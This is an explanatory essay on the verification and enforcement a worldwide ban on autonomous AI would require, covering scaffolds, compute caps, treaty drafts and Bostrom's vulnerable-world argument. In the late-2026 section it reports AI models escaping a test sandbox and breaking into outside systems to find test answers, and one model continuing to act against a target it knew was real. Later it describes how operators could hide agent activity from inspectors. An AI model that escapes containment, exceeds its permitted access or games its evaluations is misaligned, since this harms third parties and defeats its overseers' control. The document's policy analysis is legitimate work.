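# Surveillance and enforcement powers needed to police a global ban on autonomous AI

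## What would a ban on autonomous AI forbid, and what does policing it mean?

An autonomous AI system, or agent, pursues a goal through many steps with little or no human approval along the way. Some researchers, campaigners and legislators want to ban such systems, or the most capable of them, worldwide while still allowing AI that stays under human direction as a tool. As of December 2026, no binding ban of this kind exists. The proposals differ in what they would forbid, which greatly affects what a government would have to watch.

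### From training to action

Modern AI is built on neural networks, which the physicist Anthony Aguirre describes in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) as sets of billions or trillions of numbers called weights. Programmers write the instructions in a conventional program by hand, but weights come from training, in which developers run the network on many examples, score its performance, adjust the weights to improve the score, and repeat. The resulting file of weights is the model, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it. Models whose weights developers publish for anyone to download are called open-weight models.

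Training consists almost entirely of multiplications and additions, which developers run on AI chips, processors that perform enormous numbers of them at once. Each multiplication or addition is one FLOP, and the size of a training run is measured by its total FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at full speed. Running at that speed without pause, one H100 would need more than thirty years to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, and a thousand would need about twelve days.

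Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, takes far less computation. A model with 100 billion weights needs about two operations per weight for each word fragment it produces, so writing a letter of a thousand fragments takes around 2 × 10^14 FLOP. The computation used in that training run would be enough to write five billion such letters.

Suppose a traveller whose train arrived two hours late asks a model to help get the fare back. Software turns the request into numbers, and the chips combine those numbers with the model's weights to produce one fragment of text. The software adds the fragment to the request and runs the model again, repeating this until the letter to the railway is complete. The traveller reads it, corrects the date and sends it. Up to that point, the model has only produced text on a screen.

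A scaffold, which is ordinary software around the model, changes this by supplying memory, tools and a loop in which to act. The scaffold gives the model the traveller's request and a list of tools for searching the mailbox, opening web pages and filling in forms. The model still outputs only text, but that text can now name a tool in a fixed format, such as a mailbox search for the ticket. The scaffold runs the search, adds the ticket number to the text so far, and calls the model again. It repeats this process to open the railway's claims page, fill in the form and submit it. When the model outputs the agreed signal for "finished", the loop stops and the traveller gets a note that the claim has been submitted.

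The weights are the same in both cases. Adding a few lines to the scaffold, so that the loop stops before the submit button until the traveller clicks "yes", would turn the agent back into something close to a tool.

There are many stages between the letter and the agent. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, distinguish five, according to how much of the program's course depends on the model's output. Applied to the refund, they look like this:

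| Level | What the model's output settles | In the refund claim |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | The model drafts a letter; the traveller sends it |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | The software opens either the refund form or the complaints form |
| Tool call | Which function runs, and with what inputs | One mailbox search finds the ticket |
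| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next, and when to stop | The loop runs from the mailbox to the submitted claim |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which then runs | No existing tool can handle the railway's site, so the model writes a program that can, and runs it |

### Three rules that are easy to confuse

Mitchell and her co-authors, who work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, object to the last row of that table. They define fully autonomous agents as "systems capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints", and argue that nobody should develop them because the risks to people grow as people give up more control. They think semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of risk and benefit. Such a ban on autonomy would apply to an arrangement of software and permissions, so the same model weights could be lawful in one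 scaffold and unlawful in another. Their position paper is about ethics, and a legislator who adopted its proposal would have to decide what counts as a constraint. That decision would largely determine the ban's scope, since agents that write and run code inside a fenced-off workspace are already ordinary products.

A compute cap, by contrast, is a legal limit on the FLOP used to train a model, or on the rate at which the model runs, whatever the model is for. Aguirre wants governments to impose hard caps on both, by law and through security features in the chips. He fears the combination of high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence in one system. He calls AI that lacks at least one of the three Tool AI, and he would encourage it. The cap is a rough proxy for the combination he fears, because on its own it would forbid an enormous model that only answered questions and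 allow a small agent.

The EU's AI Act already uses training computation as a proxy for a model's capabilities, though it does not cap computation. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training exceeds 10^25 operations, as Bello (2026) notes in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*.

The remaining kind of rule is a ban on superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a model treaty, the draft superintelligence agreement, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their treaty would preserve access to current AI applications that they consider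 safe, so the refund agent could presumably keep filing claims. They want to prevent AI from reaching a level of capability that, according to Bello, it had not reached as of October 2026.

Capability is hard to write into law because people disagree about how to measure it. Bello gives an example from 2024, when researchers at Fudan University found that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a "red line" by being able to copy themselves. Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had crossed it. Such disagreement is a large part of why proposals mix the three rules. Scher and colleagues aim to prevent superintelligence, but their draft does this by prohibiting training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of what they estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and by restricting research into better methods. They set the limit low because, they admit, nobody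 knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities.

The best-known American bill, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, is also a mixture. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison for some violations, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). It would also forbid a list of "precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive humans and the capacity of a system to modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The provision on self-modification comes close to a rule on autonomy.

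The bill's definition of superintelligence is also much wider than the draft treaty's. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify until it does. The bill could therefore cover models much less capable than those Scher and colleagues fear, perhaps even one that needs only the right scaffold to match human performance. The bill and the treaty may thus need quite different amounts of policing.

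### Finding out and making people comply

In September 2026 Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI, asked for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between the United States and China, Roll Call reports. Verification means finding out whether a party is keeping a rule, and enforcement means making parties keep it, through penalties, seizure, shutdown or force. An institution can have one power without the other. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, inspects nuclear sites and reports what it finds, but the UN Security Council has the power to impose sanctions. In the scheme of Scher and colleagues, chip tracking and interviews with researchers belong to verification, while sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, the disruption of a forbidden project belong to enforcement. The distinction matters for any argument about surveillance, because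 a body that can punish as well as monitor poses a different sort of danger from one that can only monitor.

A verifier could watch four things.

- **Chips.** They are physical, expensive and specialised, and only a handful of companies make them. An inspector can count them, but the count leaves open what the chips are doing.
- **Computations.** Here the verifier asks what kind of work a set of chips is doing, starting with whether it is training a new model or running an old one.
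- **Model files.** At two bytes per weight, a model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and a copy works as well as the original.
- **People.** Researchers know how to build these systems and employees know what their firm is up to, so a verifier can interview them, protect those who report violations, or keep them under watch.

Enforcing a cap on large training runs mostly means monitoring chips and big computations. A ban on autonomy restricts what software does with a model, and the model itself may be legal. In the refund example, the evidence of what the software did is in the scaffold and its logs.

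### The situation in late 2026

In July 2026 two leading developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of hacking skill. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet, and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers.

Nine days later, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a review of 141,006 test runs. It found that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The models had done so without breaking out, because a misunderstanding with a contractor had left the test machines connected to the internet. The models had been told in their instructions that there was no connection. One model carried on after recognising that its target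 was real, while the most recent of the three models stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from so few uncontrolled cases.

Both episodes took place in testing, with the safeguards for public products switched off, so a law that covered only what companies sell would have missed them. The evidence of Anthropic's cases was in the company's own records, and the two organisations it had managed to reach had not detected anything.

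Campaigners were pressing for prohibition in the same months. *Say No To Reckless AI*, a declaration from Stop the Race to Replace Humans, would forbid superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. For highly autonomous systems that people may be unable to control, it would require only review before development and independent oversight. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the non-profit ControlAI had drafted. Besides the prohibition, the bill would "establish monitoring and control powers".

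Neither national bill looked close to becoming law. The British government declined to back Sobel's bill, though it is considering narrower measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*), and private members' bills very rarely pass (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). ABC News reported that the Sanders-Casar bill was unlikely to pass in what was then a Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that month that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also brought technology executives together to sign an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation (The Brussels Times, 2026, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*). His executive order of 29 September defines "super intelligence" to mean everything that "artificial intelligence" covers. Bello objects that the term can then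 no longer mark where closer checks begin.

At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible, independent oversight, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) records. States could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, in the account of The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries need common methods to evaluate and verify the risks of the most advanced systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He was asking for some of the machinery of verification, and not for a ban. (His call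 for a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons is a separate matter.)

### The dispute

Scher and colleagues, who support a ban, hold that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. They argue that a halt must cover every country, because any holdout could carry on alone, and that verification is practical so long as the most advanced development needs thousands of costly, specialised chips. Critics doubt that monitoring would stop at the largest data centres, because better methods keep lowering the computation that a given capability requires, model weights are easy to copy, and an agent is a model plus some ordinary software. They argue that enforcers would have to monitor private computers and workplaces, and would become a danger themselves. Scher and colleagues list "pathways for authoritarian risk" and leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their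 own plan, but judge the authoritarian risk to be smaller than on the present course, since AI can itself serve mass surveillance and police states. Aguirre likewise expects an unchecked race to concentrate power in a few giant companies. Much of the disagreement is about how far monitoring would have to extend beyond the largest data centres, and who would control it.

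## Does the vulnerable-world argument show that global surveillance is needed?

Critics of a worldwide ban fear that monitoring would spread from data centres to private computers and homes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) implies that the world may need monitoring on that scale anyway, because some future invention could let a handful of people destroy civilisation. Bostrom writes about technology in general and mentions AI only briefly.

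### Drawing balls from an urn

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nearly all the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one so far by luck.

His main example imagines a different history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. The energy itself is cheap. Nielsen (2023) calculates in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that a one-kilotonne explosion releases as much energy as roughly $50,000 worth of electricity.

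Bostrom imagines that Szilard had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Other physicists would soon have made the same discovery. A government could have closed the physics departments and confiscated the glass, but broken panes would have been lying around for decades. Bostrom expects that hundreds of people would each have destroyed a city, out of hatred, greed, delusion or curiosity. In the version he calls optimistic, the survivors live without electricity or glass, under constant digital monitoring, with paid informers and police raids.

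The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises from this story. If technological development continues, it holds, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

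- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do what more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- **Limited global governance.** States have no dependable way of solving problems that require them all to cooperate, least of all where vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many actors pursue money, power or status, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

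A black ball could do its damage in four ways, and malicious individuals are the problem in only one of them.

| Type | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's example | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can bring it about | The bomb made of glass, metal and a battery | Preventive policing everywhere, with global governance to bring in states that refuse |
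| Type-2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating | Nuclear arsenals so exposed that whoever strikes first escapes almost unharmed | Global governance |
| Type-2b | Very many people each gain from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up | A climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than the real one | Global governance; intensive policing only where the harmful acts are hard to observe |
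| Type-0 | A technology carries a hidden risk that even well-coordinated people would accept by mistake | A physics experiment that converts the planet into an exotic form of matter | More caution and risk assessment, which Bostrom considers weak remedies |

In Type-2a scenarios, where the danger comes mainly from governments, Bostrom thinks better domestic surveillance could just as easily make things worse. He notes that the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were very good at taxing and conscripting their own people.

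### The argument in steps

Written out as premises, the case for surveillance runs as follows.

1. If technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make devastation extremely likely in the semi-anarchic default condition.
2. Technological development will continue, since stopping it everywhere is unrealistic and would be a catastrophe in its own right.
3. Changing people's motives, keeping discoveries secret, restricting materials and deterring offenders each help in some cases, but none protects against black balls in general.
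4. A general ability to survive black balls therefore requires much stronger preventive policing and much stronger global governance.
5. Against Type-1 dangers, policing works only if the authorities can detect preparations by anyone, anywhere, as they happen.
6. A dangerous discovery might spread within days, whereas a surveillance system takes years to build.
7. So there is a reason to build the capacity for worldwide surveillance in advance, and it grows stronger the more probable premise 1 is.

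Premise 3 is less obvious than it looks. Bostrom guesses that if a government halved the number of people who want mass destruction, the danger would fall by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how powerful the technology would be. It might let one person kill a million people, ten million, or everyone alive, and he treats each tenfold step as about equally likely. There are almost four such steps between a million and eight billion. Halving the number of attackers saves civilisation only if the technology's power falls within a particular twofold range, which covers about 8% of that span.

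The conclusion in step 7 is much weaker than "the world needs global surveillance". Bostrom regards the truth of premise 1 as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He calls his finding a *pro tanto* reason, meaning one that counts in favour of something but that other reasons may outweigh. He leaves open whether it outweighs the reasons on the other side: "This paper offers no judgment about the overall balance of these arguments."

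When Nick Bostrom presented the idea at a TED conference in April 2019, Oxford's student newspaper, *Cherwell*, ran the headline "Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor". He told the newspaper that his article "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance", and that surveillance is what a *general* capacity to survive "black balls" (civilisation-destroying inventions) would require. He is partly to blame for the confusion. The article spends pages qualifying the claim, but the policy summary on its first page states flatly that civilisation "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" to have a general capacity to survive inventions that put mass destruction in anybody's hands.

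The word "general" matters for a ban on one technology, because someone who wants protection against a single, identified danger can reject premise 4 and look for a narrower measure. In biology, Bostrom suggests starting with narrower measures, such as running background checks on staff in certain laboratories and monitoring them, and having a few closely watched companies make DNA to order so that nobody needs a private machine. He warns that such measures cover only some scenarios and may not work for long.

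### The freedom tag

To show what premise 5 could involve, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, a device with microphones and with cameras facing in all directions. It continuously uploads encrypted sound and video, and AI software classifies the wearer's hand movements and the objects nearby. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover the space, as they do in most rooms and vehicles.

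To protect privacy, the system blurs intimate body parts, can withhold faces and names until an investigation needs them, and monitors the officers for abuse. Encrypting personal devices would protect nobody, because the cameras capture everything people type and everything on their screens. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name deliberately, as a reminder that a government might use the technology for other purposes.

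Bostrom supposes that the price of surveillance falls to around US$140 per person per year, so that monitoring the entire world would take less than 1% of world GDP. For eight billion people, that comes to $1.12 trillion a year. He thinks the system might pay for itself at that price through savings on ordinary policing, courts and prisons. He does not estimate what it would cost today.

Much would depend on how often the software made mistakes. Suppose, using an invented error rate, that it raised one false alarm per million person-days, or about one every 2,700 years for the average person. With eight billion people under surveillance, the officers would face 8,000 false alarms a day, or nearly three million a year. If there were also one real plotter a day, they would have to pick that person out of 8,001. At one false alarm per thousand person-days, they would face eight million false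 alarms a day.

The workload at the lower rate is manageable. Bostrom suggests in a note that the system could send each suspicious clip, anonymized, to 100 random citizens and pass it to the authorities if at least ten of them thought it worth investigating. For 8,000 clips, that means 800,000 viewings a day in a world of eight billion people. The consequences for the people in the clips are more troubling. Bostrom expects that, after a few major cities had been destroyed, the public would back a policy that jailed a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. If a single attack could kill billions, missing one plotter would matter more than all the false alarms combined.

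### How many people would want to do it?

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be more than 8,000 people worldwide. Critics consider this too pessimistic. They point out that ways of doing terrible harm have existed for decades and hardly anyone has used them. They also argue that people who want destruction for its own sake are rare and often incompetent, and that groups with political aims may be willing to bargain.

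Bostrom replies that Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. He also distinguishes how easy an attack is from how much one attack destroys. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, but if the same group could make a sufficiently deadly pathogen in that time, a single success anywhere would kill billions.

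The risk of an attack depends on how many people are both willing and able to carry it out. Suppose that K people are able, and that each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being willing. The probability that at least one of them attacks is then 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^K, which is about 1% for 10,000 able people, 63% for a million, and nearly 100% for a hundred million. These figures are again only illustrative, but they show why both sides can have a point, since the rarity of malice gives good protection while only specialists have the skill but very little once everyone has it.

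### Would defences arrive in time?

Nielsen, a physicist, calls the rival view the "Friendly World Hypothesis". According to this hypothesis, people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as weak as they are now. He sees a range of positions between the two hypotheses, and says he implicitly held the friendly one for most of his life but now has doubts about it.

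One of his arguments uses an imaginary planet where nobody has ever seen anything burn. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, which smothers fire, and its sand consists of magnesium grains with a thin inert coating. A chemist who made a little oxygen and a strong spark could ignite the sand, and the heat would break down the carbon dioxide, releasing more oxygen to feed the fire. The inhabitants would have no reason to suspect that their world was vulnerable until they understood the chemistry, and by then any of them could destroy it. The example weakens the inference from a safe past to a safe future, though it doesn't make black balls likely on Earth.

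Optimists argue that dangerous inventions tend to have countermeasures. Good vaccines and protective equipment would limit an engineered pandemic without surveillance, and faster progress would make them available sooner. Bostrom's defenders reply that a black ball is by definition an invention that devastates civilisation by default, so a pathogen that vaccines would stop in time doesn't qualify. They add that a defence has to reach everywhere, because an attacker needs to succeed only once, in one place.

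The reply is correct, but it makes the argument depend more on premise 1. Once "black ball" means "a danger that no available defence can stop", saying that black balls exist is a large claim, and neither side has evidence that settles it. Bostrom does allow for defences, since in his account a period of vulnerability ends when protection becomes affordable. He wants governments and researchers to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, but he doubts that this is enough where attack permanently keeps its advantage over defence. Nielsen agrees that protection will not arise on its own, since safety is largely a public good and markets supply too little of it. He suggests taxing technologies for the harm they do to third parties, perhaps with an "AI danger tax".

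### Surveillance as a danger in itself

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that people join the apocalyptic residual because of their experiences, and he thinks life under totalitarian rule is an important part of those experiences. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If creeping surveillance and global policing radicalise more people, they enlarge the group they are meant to guard against, which gives the authorities grounds for more surveillance.

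This mechanism is plausible, but there is very little measurement to support it. Ćirković relies on the novel and on scholars' accounts of totalitarian movements, and gives no estimate of how many people surveillance would radicalise. He also doesn't discuss how little those people might add to the risk. If halving the residual would lower the risk by only 5% or 10%, as Bostrom guesses, then by the same arithmetic doubling it would raise the risk by a similarly small amount. The radicalising effect would therefore have to be very large to cancel the benefit of a system that worked. It would be a much stronger objection to an unreliable system, which would create new enemies and still fail to stop them.

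Other critics fear the government doing the surveillance more than the people under it. States have carried out many of history's worst massacres against their own populations, and a world government able to see everything would have the means to do the same and a motive to keep the most dangerous weapons for itself. Bostrom concedes much of this. He warns that a world government would be a single point of failure, and that a surveillance system kept on standby amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism". He proposes a design he calls structured transparency, in which several independent bodies must all consent before the system operates, and each official sees only the information that the task requires. He also suggests that building a careful system in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic.

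Both suggestions are possibilities. Bostrom says that how likely such safeguards are in practice would need further study, and his paper gives no detailed example of a state that has kept such powers within bounds. Ćirković criticizes the remedy but defends Bostrom against the charge of promoting tyranny. He argues that the measures Bostrom describes become more oppressive only in proportion to the threat, and that an unlucky enough world might need them.

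### Looking into the urn first

Ćirković's other proposal is to identify the black balls in advance. He argues that Bostrom's urn makes invention look like a lottery, when technologies in fact depend on one another in ways that people can study. He compares the situation to a broken-down car. The owner sees tens of thousands of parts that might have failed, but a mechanic knows roughly what each part does and goes to the likely fault. In the same way, researchers could map possible technologies, mark the dangerous branches and steer away from them before freedom tags become necessary. As a partial model, he cites aerospace forecasting methods that combine expert surveys, patent analysis and simulation.

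This would cost far less than watching everyone, and Bostrom's argument allows for it. He modifies his urn metaphor so that the balls have textures that hint at their colours, and he thinks it sensible to avoid especially dangerous lines of research. But he notes that assessing a risk lowers it only if someone acts on the assessment. A good map of the risks would also help malicious people find dangerous technologies. Nielsen sees something like this in the history of AI, where early warnings of the danger seem to have inspired several power-oriented people to found what became the leading companies.

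With AI, at any rate, the mapping has partly happened. Plenty of people have pointed at the ball, and they disagree about its colour.

### What kind of black ball would autonomous AI be?

In a footnote, Bostrom writes that a race to build superintelligence could be a real case of Type-2a, because competition might force the leading developer to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless. No one in this scenario wants a catastrophe, and none of the relevant actors is an obscure individual. The remedy is an agreement among the competitors and an institution that can enforce it. If only large projects can build the dangerous systems, as Scher and colleagues assume in their draft treaty, then inspectors have to watch a few organisations and their suppliers, and would not need everyone in the world to wear a camera.

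The answer changes if the hardware requirement falls far enough that anyone can build such a system. An agent that helped its owner commit mass murder would then be a Type-1 danger, and the argument would support watching everyone with a suitable computer.

The Type-1 story also leaves out carelessness. Its bomb made of glass and metal requires someone who wants to blow up a city, whereas an AI agent that its makers cannot control is dangerous even when someone runs it for an ordinary purpose, such as reclaiming a train fare. If the one-in-a-million chance of malice in the earlier formula is replaced with, say, a one-in-a-thousand chance of carelessness, the probability of at least one release among 10,000 able people rises from about 1% to more than 99.9%. If uncontrollable agents were easy to build and each could cause a catastrophe, the case for watching everyone would be stronger than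 the one Bostrom made.

Milder scenarios require less surveillance. In a Type-2b vulnerability, each careless user does a little damage and the total builds up visibly, so Bostrom thinks it is enough to hold people accountable afterwards. A Type-0 vulnerability involves a hazard that even cautious and well-coordinated developers would overlook. Surveillance of the public would achieve nothing there, because the people in charge would have approved the project.

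The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 are more consistent with a danger from a few powerful developers than with one from the general public. An inspector with access to the two companies' logs could have found the break-ins. Freedom tags would have been poorly suited to finding them, because the tags show what people do with their hands, and an agent does most of its work when nobody is typing.

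The vulnerable-world argument gives a reason to watch leading AI developers now. It gives a reason to watch everyone only if ordinary people will be able to build or run catastrophic systems and no defence will be ready when they can. Bostrom's paper does not supply either premise for AI.

### The apparatus a pause would need

Seven years later, Bostrom (2026) asked in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when superintelligence should arrive if only the interests of people alive today count. His simplest model assumes that success would raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. An immediate launch then lengthens the average life unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds about 97%. In a preface he posted with the paper, he stresses that he has left out other important factors and that the analysis doesn't settle which timeline would be best overall.

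He lists several ways a pause could backfire, including the creation of "a strong control apparatus" to enforce it, after which the future "shifts in a more totalitarian direction". How much enforcement a pause needs depends on who is pausing. A leading developer that slows down and uses its lead to work on safety needs no enforcement regime, but he estimates that current leads are only a few months. A national moratorium involves regulators, and an exemption for national security could push the work into the military. A worldwide prohibition with effective verification might avoid that problem, but its enforcement regime might in time develop into "some sort of global totalitarian system". Looser enforcement would leave the work to covert programmes and the least cooperative states. He gives no probabilities for these outcomes, so the list identifies dangers without showing that they are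 likely.

In 2019 Bostrom argued that surveillance could make it safe to keep inventing, and called a general halt to technology unrealistic. In 2026 he lists the control apparatus among the drawbacks of halting one technology. The two positions are compatible, since he accepted all along that giving up especially dangerous lines of research could make sense. He also describes a pause that would need far less machinery than a permanent worldwide ban. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced when dangerous systems came within reach, the two countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to confirm that their biggest AI centres were idle.

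## Why is autonomy harder to police than the size of a training run?

A pause on large training runs would give inspectors large clusters of chips to look for. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or even 100,000 AI chips, while running it afterwards takes only a few. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, because containing one afterwards would mean monitoring even small clusters. A ban on autonomous AI would require that harder kind of monitoring from the start, because whether a system is an agent depends on how people run it, and they can run it on a few chips.

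| | Cap on training compute | Ban on autonomous operation |
|---|---|---|
| What an inspector must find out | How many operations went into the model | Which tools the model uses, whether it runs in a loop, how long it acts, and whether a person approves each step |
| Where the evidence is | Chip counts, power use and meters at large data centres | Logs of the scaffold and of the systems it acts on |
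| When someone can break the rule | During a training run that usually lasts weeks or months | At any time after training, perhaps for a few minutes |
| What remains uncertain | What the finished model can do | Whether the person who clicked "approve" had read anything |

### How a finished model becomes more autonomous

The easiest way to make an AI system more autonomous is to change its scaffold, the software built around the model. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) describe how an agent with the same model, tools and computer could handle the same request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, at different levels of autonomy. In the least autonomous version, the user plans the work, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when asked. In the most autonomous version, the agent finds the literature, downloads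 data, writes the analysis code and delivers a finished report, and the user can only watch or switch it off. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, likewise warn that one model can have very different "agentic profiles" depending on its tools and surroundings.

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, can make it better at using tools. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) cites a rule of thumb that training takes six operations per weight for each word fragment. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model with 100 billion weights on 100 million fragments of worked examples, an invented but plausible amount. That takes 6 × 10^19 FLOP, about as much as one H100 performs in 17 hours at full speed. The draft superintelligence agreement by Scher and colleagues would prohibit such training only above 10^23 FLOP, more than 1,600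 times as much.

Developers can also let a model run for longer before it answers. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared published test results to see how far this can replace training. On a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million word fragments to reach a score of 70%, while models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. The smaller training run thus cost about 14 times as much text at the other end. (He gives the exchange rate as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25, but his own token counts give 14.)

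This is less of a problem for a compute cap than it might seem, because the gains flattened out in every period he examined and models with more training scored higher at any given length of output. He concludes that training thresholds remain useful, though he had little data for some comparisons and relied on estimates of training compute for most closed models. His tests also measured capability rather than autonomy, and a model can become more autonomous without becoming more capable.

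Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* examined Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Among the longest sessions, the time it worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. Because the rise was smooth across model releases, Anthropic suggested that existing models are capable of more autonomy than they exercise. By changing a setting, users let the agent act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions when they were new to it, and in over 40% once they were experienced.

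### One model, two jobs

Suppose a letting agency runs a legally permitted open-weight model with 100 billion weights on an office machine with eight AI chips. On Monday, tenants ask it a thousand questions about their leases, and it reads and writes a million word fragments in answering them. On Tuesday, the staff connect it to the office mailbox, the bank account and a plumber's booking page, tell it to deal with leaks and unpaid rent, and go home. The model takes 500 steps and again reads and writes a million fragments.

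Each day's work comes to about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, which a single H100 at full speed would finish in 200 seconds. A meter on the chips would show the same total for both days. Barnett suggests that verifiers might confirm that chips run only approved models if dangerous models existed. That check would not distinguish the two days either, because the approved model ran on both.

The timing of the requests would be a first clue. On Monday they arrive whenever tenants have questions, while on Tuesday each request follows within a second of the last result. The agency could hide this pattern by adding random delays. The scaffold's log of tool calls is much better evidence because it records the emails, bookings and payments, but it also contains the tenants' names, the condition of their bathrooms and the amounts they owe. An approval log would show whether a clerk confirmed each payment, but also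 when the clerk was at work and how quickly he or she made decisions.

An inspector could ask for less, such as a list of times with a "yes" or "no" for human approval. But the agency could then write a short program that clicks "yes". To detect the program, the inspector would need more information, such as what was on the clerk's screen and whether anyone was sitting in front of it. Researchers are working on ways to check inference without exposing its contents, but enforcing a rule about human approval also requires evidence about what the person did.

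Companies already collect many of these records. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* sorted coding agents by how long they ran between human inputs, then combined those logs with productivity data from GitHub, where programmers store their code. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people, partly to learn whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex work. Its method was meant to preserve privacy, but logs that show how independently an agent works can also show how good its user is at the job.

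If the letting agency rented the model from a large provider, a regulator could start with that provider's records. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, points out that Anthropic can measure things about Claude Code that nobody else can, because it has full access to the usage data. Regulators could therefore check a good deal of agent activity through a few companies, but they would miss the machine in the agency's office, which sends no usage data to anyone.

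### Attempts to measure autonomy

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel found no standard way to classify or measure an AI agent's autonomy. They propose a scale from A.0 to A.5, adapted from the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. The scale describes degrees of oversight in words, and an inspector would still have to decide which description fits.

Feng and colleagues come closer to a test. They define five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An independent body would issue each agent with an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level at which it may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and surroundings. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing any of these.

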